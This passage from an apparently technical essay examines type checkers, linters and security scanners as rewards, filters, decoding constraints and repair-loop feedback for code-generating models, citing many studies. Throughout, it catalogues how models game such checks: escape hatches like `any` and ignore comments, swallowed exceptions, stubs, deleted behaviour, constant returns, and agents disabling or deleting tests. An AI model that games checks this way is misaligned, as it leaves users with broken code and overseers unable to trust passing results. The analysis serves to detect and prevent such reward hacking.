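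The ninefold difference is between average counts per pull request, so it does not mean that an agent's change is nine times as likely to contain `any`. A minority of pull requests probably added most of the `any`s, because the study's effect size of 0.32 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. The counts are also not adjusted for the number of lines changed, and the agents' changes contained more type features of every kind. Among the agents, GitHub Copilot removed more `any`s than it added, while Cursor added 2.46 for each one it removed.

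The study by Lee and colleagues is weak evidence that reviewers overlook `any`. They found it surprising that reviewers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the human ones, but reviewers also rejected 42.6% of the agents' and 2.6% of the human ones. If these figures cover the same pull requests, about 72% of the human ones had no decision yet, and reviewers accepted 91% of the decided human pull requests and 52% of the decided agent ones.

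Banning `any` in training is meant to stop the model from earning the reward for code that the checker has not checked. The ban may not prevent bugs in general. *To Type or Not to Type?* found no significant relation between avoiding `any` and having fewer bugs in human-written TypeScript projects, though the programmers in those projects were not rewarded for passing the checker.

Searching the text for escape hatches works badly. Python has an ordinary built-in function called `any`, and a search for `Any` misses a program that imports it under another name. A tool that parses the program can resolve names, but it has to scan for comments separately, because Python's standard parser discards them. Even a perfect ban leaves the values of type `Any` that come from libraries. This body returns a list, contains no banned construct and passes strict mode:

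```python
result: float = json.loads(json.dumps(sorted(xs)))
return result
```

`json.loads` returns `Any`, so mypy lets a program assign the result to a variable declared as `float`. The mypy option `--disallow-any-expr` rejects every expression of type `Any`, but it also rejects many correct programs that read JSON or use libraries without type information.

Some uses of escape hatches are justified. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a system of agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent cannot remove an error without changing what the program does, it inserts a comment that suppresses the error. Some of these comments mark real bugs for a person to look at. Others mark working code that TypeScript cannot type, such as code that relies on automatic conversion between types, and a total ban on escape hatches would reject that code.

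Deducting reward for each escape hatch, instead of rejecting the program, fails if the deduction is too small relative to the reward for acceptance. Suppose an accepted program earns 1, minus 0.1 for each ignore comment. Silencing an error then earns 0.9 and leaving it in earns 0, so the policy learns to silence errors.

False rejections seem to be uncommon for TypeScript at ordinary settings. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translated Python benchmarks into other languages, tested TypeScript programs from OpenAI's Codex with and without type checking and found no significant difference in pass rate. This result does not rule out false rejections, and Mündler and colleagues later found a few. But it suggests that a trainer should measure *r* again after adding strict flags and bans, which may well cause most of the false rejections.

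A model with access to the project's files can switch the checker off more easily by changing its settings. Yang and colleagues found that mypy and four other Python linters each take settings from the command line, a project configuration file, a dedicated file and comments in the code. The comment `# mypy: ignore-errors` at the top of a file silences mypy for the whole file. According to *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for enforcing test-driven development, agents already disable or delete tests to make a test suite pass, so some developers propose making tests immutable. A trainer can similarly protect the checker's settings by supplying them from outside the project and rejecting any program that contains its own. This rejects almost no correct programs unless the task involves configuration.

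### Weakening the annotation

To keep a model from changing the signature of `median`, a trainer can add one line in a file that the model cannot edit:

```python
check: Callable[[list[float]], float] = median
```

Mypy reports an error here if `median` returns `object`. It allows `median` to accept `Sequence[float]`, a broader type that includes lists, so a more general correct solution still passes. A version that returns `Any` or has no annotations also passes, so the trainer has to check for those separately.

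Precise signatures may even help the model. When *MultiPL-E* replaced all the types in its TypeScript signatures with `any`, Codex's results fell by 2.5%. Removing the annotations from the Python prompts made no significant difference.

The task prescribes only the outer signature, so the model can still give its own helpers and variables vague types. Yee and Guha (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, show how much vague types can distort the checker's acceptance of programs. They used three models to add types to 513 JavaScript packages. They called an annotation trivial if it was `any`, an array of `any`, or `Function`, which allows a function with any arguments and any result.

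| Model | Files with no errors | Trivial annotations in those files | Annotations that match human-written ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTyper | 43.4% | about 60% | 32.1% |
| LambdaNet | 25.2% | about 25% | 41.5% |
| InCoder | 69.2% | about 40% | 27.3% |

Ranking the models by acceptance gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by agreement with human annotations. Vague types explain only part of this, because InCoder annotated only function parameters in this study and so had fewer chances to cause an error. The models are also old and were adding types to existing code. Current models would do far better.

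One vague annotation can hide another that is wrong. In one of the packages, LambdaNet gave a parameter the type `number` although the program passes it a string. LambdaNet had also declared the function itself as `Function`, so the checker did not compare the arguments with the parameters and accepted the wrong type.

A trainer can score how precisely a program is typed. Cassano, Yee and colleagues (2023), in *Type Prediction With Program Decomposition and Fill-in-the-Type Training*, proposed a measure called *typedness*, in which lower is better. Each type in the program gets a penalty: 1 for `unknown`, 0.5 for `any`, `Function` or a missing annotation, 0.2 for `undefined` or `null`, and 0 for everything else. Then

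typedness = 1000 × sum of the penalties / number of types

OpenTau generates several annotated versions of a TypeScript program and returns the one with the fewest type errors. It breaks ties with a typedness score, which is lower when the types are more precise. For example, the signature `median(xs: any): number` contains two types and scores 250. Compared with using the same model to annotate each file whole, OpenTau raised the share of files that type check from 39.9% to 47.4%, and the average score of those files fell from 200.9 to 154.6. More programs therefore passed without the types becoming vaguer, although some of the drop in score came from the compiler filling in variable types for OpenTau but not for the baseline.

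Cassano and colleagues designed typedness to compare finished programs, and it would make a poor reward. The score is an average penalty, so a model can lower it by adding variables with precise types. Adding eight unused variables of type `number` to the signature above lowers the score from 250 to 50. The score also penalizes `unknown` twice as heavily as `any`, even though `unknown` is safer because TypeScript requires a program to test an `unknown` value before using it, but not an `any` value. A policy trained on this reward would learn to replace `unknown` with `any`. Adding up the penalties instead of averaging them, and giving `any` the larger penalty, would remove both problems.

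That would still not catch types that are specific but too wide. *Getting Python Types Right with RIGHTTYPER* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) describes a tool that recorded the argument types as an addition function ran on two numbers and then on two strings. It annotated each argument as "a float or a string", which wrongly allows one of each. Mypy reported an error because the function adds its arguments directly, but in general such annotations can let errors through.

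Requiring annotations everywhere has a particular drawback in Python. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger cite a study of almost ten thousand popular Python repositories, only 7% of which used annotations at all. A model that learned from such code will write correct but unannotated helpers like `middle`, and strict mode will reject them. The model can easily learn to fix this, because it only has to add annotations and can keep its algorithm.

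### Moving the failure to run time

The `median` that catches an `IndexError` and hides it is worse than one that crashes, because the user gets a wrong number and no warning. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) used a purpose-built scanner to compare 955 AI-attributed files with 955 human-written files in the same languages and of similar size. The scanner reported 263 exception-handling problems in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. In a typical example, a function tries to save data, logs a warning if the save fails, and returns the status "ok" either way.

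Parris suggests that training on human feedback causes the pattern, since people judge a crash more harshly than a wrong result. The comparison cannot test this, because it does not include the same model before and after such training. It also did not match the files by kind of software, and in a smaller pilot the AI and human Python files had almost the same rate of serious findings. But the scanner found more problems with background tasks in the human files, so it does not just flag AI code more across the board. Whatever the cause, a reward from a type checker would probably encourage swallowed exceptions, at least alongside tests that only look for crashes, because the handler prevents the crash and the checker does not penalize it.

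A static rule can catch the most obvious cases. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*, wrote a checker for scripts that control chip-design software. It parses each script and looks for four kinds of misuse, including silently swallowed exceptions. It flagged none of 158 reference solutions, but with a sample of that size the true rate of false rejections could still be almost 2%, and it could be higher on correct programs that a model writes in its own style. An agent that received the checker's findings before submitting its work passed 87.3% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% without them. This was a single run with all four rules, so the exception rule's contribution is unclear.

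A rule against every exception handler that returns a default would reject correct programs, such as one that returns `None` for non-numeric text as the task requires. The rule is also easy to evade, because `if len(xs) < 3: return 0.0` hides the same crash in `median` without a handler.

The trainer can catch `raise NotImplementedError` stubs by rejecting any function that is annotated to return a value but has no path to a `return`. This rule also catches a body that is only an endless loop. Its main drawback is that it rejects legitimate base-class methods that raise this exception because subclasses must implement them. A model can get around the rule by raising an exception under a condition that is always true, such as `if len(xs) >= 0: raise ValueError`, and then adding a `return` that never runs.

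Banning `raise` altogether would make matters worse. An empty list has no median, so Python's `statistics.median` raises an error for it. The ban would reject a correct program that does the same and accept an incorrect one that returns 0.

### Deleting the behaviour

When a model edits an existing program, removing the code with the type error is often easier than fixing it. In the extreme case, a reward only for passing the checker can teach a model to produce an empty file, which passes every type checker. The `check` line above catches a missing `median`, because mypy reports an undefined name, but not a `median` with half its body removed.

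A wrong annotation can have much the same effect as a deletion. One function in Yee and Guha's packages converts another function to a different style and raises an exception if its argument is not a function. LambdaNet annotated that argument as a string. The file type checks, but passing a string, as the annotation requires, always raises the exception.

If the task is only to add types, comparing the program before and after the edit, with types removed, is an almost exact countermeasure. The TypeScript compiler removes types when it produces JavaScript, so adding them should leave the JavaScript unchanged. After each edit, *AgenticTyper* compiles the program, compares the output with the compiled original and alerts the agent to any difference. In Python, a trainer could strip the annotations from both versions and compare the syntax trees.

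The comparison also flags harmless rewrites, and *AgenticTyper* uses it only in the first two of its three phases. The third phase enables strict checking, which often requires restructuring the code, for example to handle missing values. Casts and `any` do not change the compiled program, so the comparison misses them and must be combined with a limit on these escape hatches. It also doesn't help when the task asks for new behaviour, because the program is then supposed to change.

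### Well typed but wrong

A `median` function whose body is `return 0.0` or `return xs[0]` passes the type checker without using an escape hatch, hiding an error or changing the signature. Its type allows any function from a list of numbers to a number, not only one that computes the median.

A more general signature would let fewer programs pass. With `def pick[T](xs: list[T]) -> T`, where `T` can be any type, the checker would reject `return 0.0` because nothing guarantees that 0.0 belongs to `T`. But it would still accept `return xs[0]`, and it would also reject the correct median, which has to add two elements and halve the result.

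Linters can also catch the constant. Pylint has a rule against unused arguments, which `return 0.0` breaks. The rule also flags correct functions that accept an argument only to fit an interface, and a model can satisfy it with `return 0.0 * len(xs)`. It does not catch `return xs[0]`, which would be correct if the task had asked for the first element. To reject `return xs[0]`, a trainer has to supply information about what a median is, either as tests or as a specification precise enough for a checker to prove that the program meets it.

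## Using the checker to choose or constrain outputs without training

How a developer uses the checker's output also affects how often users get wrong programs that pass the checker. Without changing the model's weights, a developer can discard programs that the checker rejects, rank several programs by a score from the checker, or use it during generation to block tokens that would lead to a rejected program.

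### Why selection exploits a checker less than training

Suppose a developer samples programs for a task until the checker accepts one. If the checker accepts a share *a* of what the model writes for that task, each accepted program *y* comes out with probability

π(*y* | *x*, accepted) = π(*y* | *x*) / *a*

Filtering therefore multiplies the probability of every accepted program, right or wrong, by 1/*a*, where *a* is the fraction of the model's programs that the checker accepts. If *a* is 0.9, an accepted stub that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts makes up about 1.1 in 1,000 programs after filtering. The filter can only select from programs the model already writes.

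Training has no such limit, because each update changes what the model writes next. In the earlier GRPO example, the only accepted program in a group of eight was `return ""`, and the update made it more probable. Selecting from the same eight programs would also yield `return ""`, but would leave the model unchanged for the next task.

The limit is weak on tasks where the model rarely writes a program the checker accepts. If the checker accepts 2% of the programs for a task and half of those are stubs, half of the selected programs will be stubs. A very low acceptance rate on a task is therefore a good reason to return no program.

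Ranking is riskier than filtering because a score, such as the number of warnings, can favour one accepted program over another. If a model writes a certain stub 1% of the time and that stub always gets the best score, picking the best of 100 samples returns the stub 63% of the time. Picking the best of *n* samples can multiply a program's probability by up to *n*, so a score used to rank hundreds of samples needs almost as much scrutiny as a training reward.

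### What filtering adds in practice

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared low-compute ways to choose among Python programs. Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B wrote 128 programs for each problem. A filter removed some of them, and a small language model trained to predict correctness ranked the rest. The table gives results for a ranker with 1.5 billion parameters. It shows how often the top-ranked program out of 64 was correct on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

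| Filter before ranking | Top-ranked program correct |
|---|---|
| None | 6.34% |
| Syntax errors | 6.58% |
| Pylint errors | 6.60% |
| First test | 16.86% |
| First ten tests | 18.06% |

The syntax filter removed only 1.30% of the programs on average, and the Pylint filter removed 2.62%. Their gains of about a quarter of a point are well within the uncertainty of the measurements. A filter improves the final choice only when it removes a wrong program that would otherwise have come first. The ranker had already placed the programs that the syntax filter removed 97th out of 128 on average, compared with 65th for programs that failed tests.

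Linting was not always faster than testing either. When Orlanski and colleagues replaced the ranker with a majority vote, their system processed, on CodeContests, 302 programs per second with Pylint and 132 with one test. On HumanEval, it processed 633 with Pylint and 1,021 with one test. A dedicated type checker might remove a few more programs than Pylint, but it would have to remove many more to match a single test.

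A compiler is a more useful filter when the model's output often fails to compile. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn compiled programs back into C source code, sampling 100 candidates for each input. In the hardest of their four set-ups, a model worked from the assembly code of real-world functions. The compiler rejected all 100 candidates for 572 of 1,000 inputs, which showed that the model had no usable answer for them.

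For the remaining 428 inputs, a random choice among the candidates that compiled was correct 59.4% of the time, although 75.7% of the inputs had at least one correct candidate. Across the four set-ups, this gap ranged from 16.3 to 33.4 percentage points. The best selector that did not run the code usually picked the candidate the model had given the highest probability per token. It gained 5 to 8 points over random choice in three set-ups and less than one point in the fourth. In the fourth, a selector that ran the candidates reached 86.3%, compared with 69.5% for random choice.

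Type checking also seems to help more in languages with richer types. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied the translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They discarded translations that did not type check, then applied self-consistency, which picks the answer most samples agree on. Together, the two steps raised accuracy on the ProofNet benchmark by up to 18.4 percentage points, so the filter's own contribution may be much smaller.

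A filter can be worthwhile even if passing it is only weak evidence that code is correct. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent acts by writing Scala code, and the compiler checks each piece before any of it runs. In one example, the agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code subtracts 50 but returns a string instead of an integer. The compiler rejects the whole piece, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that finds such errors only at run time, the subtraction would already have happened.

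The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the agent wrote for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions. The agent still answered only 27.1% of the questions correctly, though many of its mistakes probably came from its searches rather than its code. Checking the code before it runs is useful here because it prevents half-finished actions.

### How type-constrained decoding works

Filtering discards a whole program because of one bad token. Constrained decoding blocks the token and lets the model continue. In the version by Mündler and colleagues, the decoder, the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, works as follows:

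1. It draws a token from the model's probability distribution.
2. A *completion engine* tests whether the program so far, with this token added, could still become a well-typed program.
3. If it could, the decoder keeps the token. Otherwise the decoder sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the other probabilities and draws again.
4. The decoder accepts the token that ends the program only if the program is complete and well typed.

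An ordinary type checker cannot do the second step, because it expects a finished program and would reject almost every unfinished one. Suppose the model has written this much TypeScript:

```typescript
function label(n: number): string {
    const rounded = Math.round(n);
    return rounded
```

The function has to return a string, but `rounded` is a number. The engine would treat some possible continuations like this:

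| Next text | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | block | the function would return a number |
| `()` | block | a number is not a function |
| `.length` | block | numbers have no such member |
| `Up` | block | the program has not declared a name that starts with `roundedUp` |
| `.toString` | keep | calling it gives a string |

The engine reads the program one character at a time. It tracks the construct it is inside, the declared names and their types, and the type the context requires. It drops every interpretation that cannot lead to a well-typed program.

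Expressions are the hard part, because a value of the wrong type may still be extended into an expression of the right type. The engine searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. In the example, it starts at `number`. Accessing the member `toString` leads to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`, the required type, so the engine keeps `.toString`.

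This graph is infinite, because functions can return functions that return further functions. The search therefore skips complicated types unless they lead to a basic type it has not yet reached. As a result, the engine is sound but incomplete. Every token it keeps can lead to a well-typed program, but it sometimes blocks a token that could have led to one.

The checks made generation take 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, averaged over six models. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time. Earlier systems tested every token in the vocabulary before drawing one, but when Mündler and colleagues tried this with their engine, every task timed out. Both methods need the model's next-token probabilities, which providers of closed models generally do not share in full.

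### Opposite results from the same constrainer

In April 2025, Mündler and colleagues reported that type constraints removed about three quarters of the compile errors on HumanEval and more than half on MBPP. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% relative to unconstrained generation. In one example, DeepSeek Coder 33B was writing a function to find a number's largest divisor. The engine did not let the model end the function after its loop without a return statement, and the model added `return 1`.

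In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues published a larger test of the same constrainer. They ran the same six models on HumanEval at three temperatures, ten times each, and two of the models on MBPP as well. Unconstrained decoding had the higher average pass rate in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22.

The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed all tests at temperature 1.0, which both studies used. The 2025 columns come from Mündler's group and the 2026 columns from Biagiola's.

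| Model | 2025, unconstrained | 2025, constrained | 2026, unconstrained | 2026, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

The unconstrained results are within three points of each other for every model, so the disagreement has to come from how the two groups applied the constraints.

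In the 2026 study, constraining raised the share of Gemma-2-2B's programs that compiled at this temperature from 83.3% to 87.6%, but lowered Qwen's from 97.2% to 94.2%. A constrainer can lower the compile rate because the model sometimes keeps writing until it hits the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, and the unfinished program usually does not compile. The models almost never hit the limit without constraints.

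### Valid programs that the constrainer blocks

Biagiola and colleagues explain the losses with three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those that compile, and those the constrainer allows. Constraining is meant to block likely programs that don't compile, but an incomplete constrainer also blocks some that do. The model then has to write something less likely, an effect Biagiola and colleagues call *incompleteness bias*.

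One HumanEval task is to count the even and odd palindromes from 1 to *n*. A natural solution calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it below the main function. TypeScript allows this, but the constrainer accepts only names the program has already declared. It lets the model write `is`, because some built-in functions start with those letters, and then blocks `Palindrome`.

The model completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". It takes a number and returns a Boolean, so the types fit. The model then tries to write the palindrome test in a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls. The result compiles, but `isNaN` returns false for every integer, so both counts stay at zero. In other cases, being forced to write `isNaN` made the model repeat the same text until it reached a limit.

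The continuation `Up` in the earlier table is another example. TypeScript would accept `return roundedUp(n)` if the program declared a suitable function `roundedUp` further down.

Biagiola and colleagues measured how often the constrainer rejects valid programs. They took 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The constrainer's incremental checker rejected 982 of them (23%). The rejections were concentrated on certain tasks. For 37 of the 159 HumanEval tasks, fewer than a tenth of the model's solutions passed the incremental checker. The number was 40 for Qwen-2.5-32B, a stronger model.

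The paper also defines a general measure of *alignment*, the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. This measure is hard to use because TypeScript allows infinitely many programs. The 23% figure is more informative because anyone can measure it, and it gives more weight to the programs the model writes most often.

Unfinished programs account for only part of the loss. At temperature 0.1, constraints lowered Qwen's pass rate on HumanEval from 82.3% to 72.3%, but only 3.5% of its programs hit a limit. Among the programs that compiled, the share that was correct fell from 83.9% to 79.5%, so some finished programs were probably wrong in the same way as the one with `isNaN`. The constrainer also crashed on some programs. When Biagiola and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen to write programs that the constrainer accepts, crashes fell by about three percentage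 points. These crashes are software faults that better engineering might fix without making the constrainer more complete.

### Distortion from blocking one token at a time

Constrained decoding can distort the output even when the constrainer blocks only real errors. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives an example in which the model has written `matrix_` and assigns a probability of 99.59% to `rank` as the next token. The name `matrix_rank` is invalid there, and the correct code is `linalg.matrix_rank`. The constrainer correctly blocks `rank`, but the model must still continue from `matrix_`.

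Suppose the model starts 60% of its programs with `matrix_` and 40% with `linalg.`. Only 0.5% of the `matrix_` programs are valid, but all of the `linalg.` programs are. Out of 1,000 unconstrained programs, 3 valid ones start with `matrix_` and 400 with `linalg.`, so a filter that discards invalid programs returns a `linalg.` program more than 99% of the time. Constrained decoding cannot go back and change `matrix_`, so 60% of its programs still start that way, with continuations the model almost never writes. This raises the probability of valid `matrix_` programs from 0.3% to 60%, a factor of 200, while a filter would raise it by a factor of only about 2.5.

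To match the filter's results, the decoder would have to adjust the probability of each token *t* after the program so far, *s*:

P(*t* | *s*) ∝ π(*t* | *s*) × *E*(*s*, *t*)

Here *E*(*s*, *t*) is the probability that the model, continuing without constraints after *t*, will produce a valid program. Constrained decoding in effect sets *E* to 1 if any valid continuation exists and to 0 otherwise. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that computing *E* exactly is intractable because it depends on every possible continuation. It also reports that constrained models, especially smaller ones, sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. A repetition penalty can stop the loop, but the distribution remains distorted.

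Another remedy is to let the decoder backtrack. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares methods by how far they go back after an error. Ordinary constrained decoding returns to the point just before the bad token, while the ASAp method returns to the start of the program. The paper's method picks a point at random, most often a recent token where the model's probabilities were spread over several options. Going back further takes more time but brings the results closer to those of a filter. *AdapTrack* also backtracks, which in its example leads the model to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

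Backtracking could let the model return to the start of the main function and define the helper `isPalindrome` there, but the TypeScript constrainer would still reject using it before it is defined.

### The TOML experiment

To isolate the effect of incompleteness, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a configuration file format with a grammar simple enough for a constrainer to allow every valid document. They tested this complete constrainer on 100 tasks, then made it incomplete by forbidding one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of documents that exactly matched the reference solution, averaged over ten runs.

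| Constrainer | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Forbids comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Forbids dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| Forbids all optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Forbids the space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

Compared with no constraints, the complete constrainer increased the number of exact matches by 54% for Gemma and 2.5% for Qwen-2.5. It made no difference for Qwen-3-Coder-Next, the newest of the three models. Excluding documents that timed out, only 0.2% of that model's documents had syntax errors.

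Forbidding the space before `=` cut that model's exact matches by 97% relative to the complete constrainer, and 97% of its documents ran out of time or tokens. The restriction changes a single symbol in the grammar, and TOML never requires that space. But models probably write `key = value` so consistently that forbidding the space leads them to produce text unlike anything they would normally write.

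The damage therefore depends more on how often the model uses a feature than on how much of the language the feature makes up. Comments and dotted keys hardly mattered. But forbidding all optional spaces, a stricter rule than forbidding one, did less damage to two of the models and more to Qwen-2.5, for unclear reasons. The experiment constrained only syntax, so its gains do not show how much a complete type constrainer would help.

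### What explains the disagreement

Because their engine did not support all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without constraints and kept it if it compiled. Otherwise, they generated a new one with constraints. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start. Constraining from the start would have blocked the 982 valid programs that the incremental checker rejected, while Mündler and colleagues' procedure would have kept them.

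The first procedure is a reasonable way to estimate what a complete engine would do. If a program compiles, each of its prefixes can be extended into a well-typed program, so a complete engine would not have blocked any of its tokens. The 2025 study therefore estimates the benefit of an engine that does not yet exist, while the 2026 study measures the existing engine.

Under the first procedure, however, the pass rate cannot fall. Programs that compile keep their results, and programs that don't compile already count as wrong, so replacing them cannot lower the rate. The improvement in all six models is therefore not evidence that constraints are harmless.

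Even the size of the improvement may have little to do with types, because the failed programs got a second attempt and the 2025 comparison does not include second attempts without constraints. For Qwen-2.5-32B, 17 of 636 HumanEval programs failed to compile, and the constrained attempts produced about 14 more correct programs. Unconstrained second attempts would also produce about 14 if they succeeded at the model's average rate of 79.6%. For Gemma 2 2B, 103 programs failed to compile and the constrained attempts produced about 7 more correct ones, while unconstrained attempts at that model's average rate would produce 30. Programs probably fail to compile more often on harder tasks, so unconstrained attempts would do worse than these estimates. But they could still match the constrained attempts, and a direct comparison would be easy to run.

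Temperature and generation limits do not explain the disagreement, since the losses also appear at temperature 1.0 and both studies allowed 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds. It is unclear how much of the loss in the 2026 study comes from incompleteness and how much from crashes or slow software.

It is also unclear whether a complete engine for TypeScript would be worth building. A TypeScript program can call a function before declaring it, so a complete engine would have to accept almost any new function name and then keep the model from ending the program until it had declared the function. It would therefore no longer catch a misspelled function name when the model writes it.

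For now, a developer can generate programs without constraints, run the real compiler, and retry with constraints only when a program fails. If the developer would discard programs that don't compile anyway, this cannot lose a correct program. Before constraining every program from its first token, it makes sense to run the constrainer on programs that the model has written and the compiler has accepted. If it rejects anywhere near 23% of them, that is a good reason not to constrain every program.

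## Giving the checker's reports back to the model for repair

When a program fails type checking, a developer can show the checker's message to the model and ask for a corrected version. Retrying from scratch would discard that information. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) evaluates systems that work this way and describes their usual design, called a *repair loop*. The model generates a program, a validator checks it, the system returns any errors to the model, and the model revises the program. The loop ends when the validator finds no errors or after a fixed number of rounds.

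Suppose a model writes this version of `median`:

```python
def median(xs: list[float]) -> float:
    ys = sorted(xs)
    return ys[len(ys) / 2]
```

Mypy reports that a list does not accept a `float` as an index. In Python, `/` produces a `float` even when the result is whole. The model changes `/` to `//`, which rounds down to an integer. Mypy now accepts the function, so the loop stops. The function is correct for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle numbers instead of their average. Mypy does not report this error because it is not a type error.

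### Optimising against the checker within one session

A repair loop does not change the model's weights, but it still optimises the program against the checker, because the model writes each revision in response to the checker's last report. Filtering only selects among programs the model already writes, whereas the reports also change what it writes next. Suppose 0.1% of the model's first drafts contain an ignore comment, but the model adds one to 20% of the programs it revises after a type error. If the checker rejects 10% of first drafts, about 2% of the final programs will contain an ignore comment, compared with about 0.1% after filtering. The problem does not grow from task to task, as it can in training, because each session starts with the same model.

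*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of optimisation in essay editing. One language model revised an essay and another rated it and gave feedback. The ratings rose while the quality judged by people stayed the same or fell. The severity depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and evaluator shared. Undeserved approval is harder to get from a type checker than from a language model, but a revision can also reduce the errors a checker reports without improving the program.

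Repair loops often help. *LLMLOOP* (2026) describes one for Java that raised pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, from 76.22% to 90.24% on a benchmark of short functions. That loop also generates tests and uses them to find bugs, so the compiler's feedback accounts for only part of the gain. In Idris, a language whose types can state detailed properties of a program, *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that the compiler's feedback helped GPT-5 more than feedback from running the code.

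### Twelve gains by the scanner's count, two by the oracle's

To tell whether a loop improves programs or only their standing with the checker, an evaluator needs an oracle that plays no part in the loop. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used such oracles to study security scanners. They compared seven strategies on three models and three sets of Python tasks:

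- The baseline gives the model no feedback.
- Self-Refine asks the model to criticise and rewrite its own program, without a scanner.
- FDSP shows the model the scanner's report and has it try several fixes. Lunghi and colleagues ran it once with the scanner Bandit and once with Semgrep, and count these as two strategies.
- PromSec rewrites the program to reduce the number of problems Bandit finds, but never shows the model the report.
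- Comment and Steering, the two new strategies, run Semgrep after each line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code and lets the model continue with a warning. Comment puts the warning in the program, and Steering puts it in the prompt.

Of the three sets, RiskyPy suits this approach best because it contains only tasks for which a scanner had flagged a model's solution. A language model judged whether each program worked and whether it was secure. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models.

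| Strategy | Works | Works and is secure | Works and has no alerts | Tokens, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 8.5 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |

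Steering raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, even though fewer programs were functional. Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner, so much of the gain may come from having the model reconsider its code. But steering needed less than a tenth as many tokens. No strategy significantly improved this share for either of the other models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B.

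Four of the strategies, the two versions of FDSP plus Comment and Steering, show the model a scanner's alerts. Testing each with three models gives twelve comparisons with the baseline on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all twelve. The share of working programs that the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two and fell, though not significantly, in seven. A larger sample might have produced one or two more significant gains in the judge's verdicts, but still far fewer than twelve.

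Models may learn to hide a vulnerability from the scanner without removing it, but false alarms probably explain more of the gap. The published percentages imply that 115 of DeepSeek's 219 baseline programs on RiskyPy were functional and secure, and that the scanners flagged 99 of those 115. Rewriting these 99 programs to remove the alerts would raise the share that the scanners count as secure by 45 percentage points without making any program more secure, and each rewrite could break a good program.

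The judge's verdicts are also noisy. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, and the judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

SecEvalPlus, another of the three sets, measures security with tests and shows the opposite problem. Depending on the model, 62.0% to 87.3% of the functional programs failed at least one security test, but the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of these. A repair loop that stops when the scanner reports nothing would accept at least 94% of the insecure programs without revision.

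### Reports that contradict the task

In BaxBench, the third set, the models write web servers that each run in a container, an isolated environment on the host machine. The task requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from outside the container. Semgrep has a rule against this address because using it can expose a server that should be private. A model that changes its code to satisfy the rule typically switches to an address that only programs inside the container can reach, which makes the server useless.

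Steering prompted the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the baseline program worked, the models still removed the required address. Lunghi and colleagues call this *overcompliance*. People who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them, but that doesn't break working code.

Overcompliance can make code look more secure. With Steering, the share of servers DeepSeek wrote that attacks could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the attacks could no longer reach some of them. But the share of servers that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted every attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

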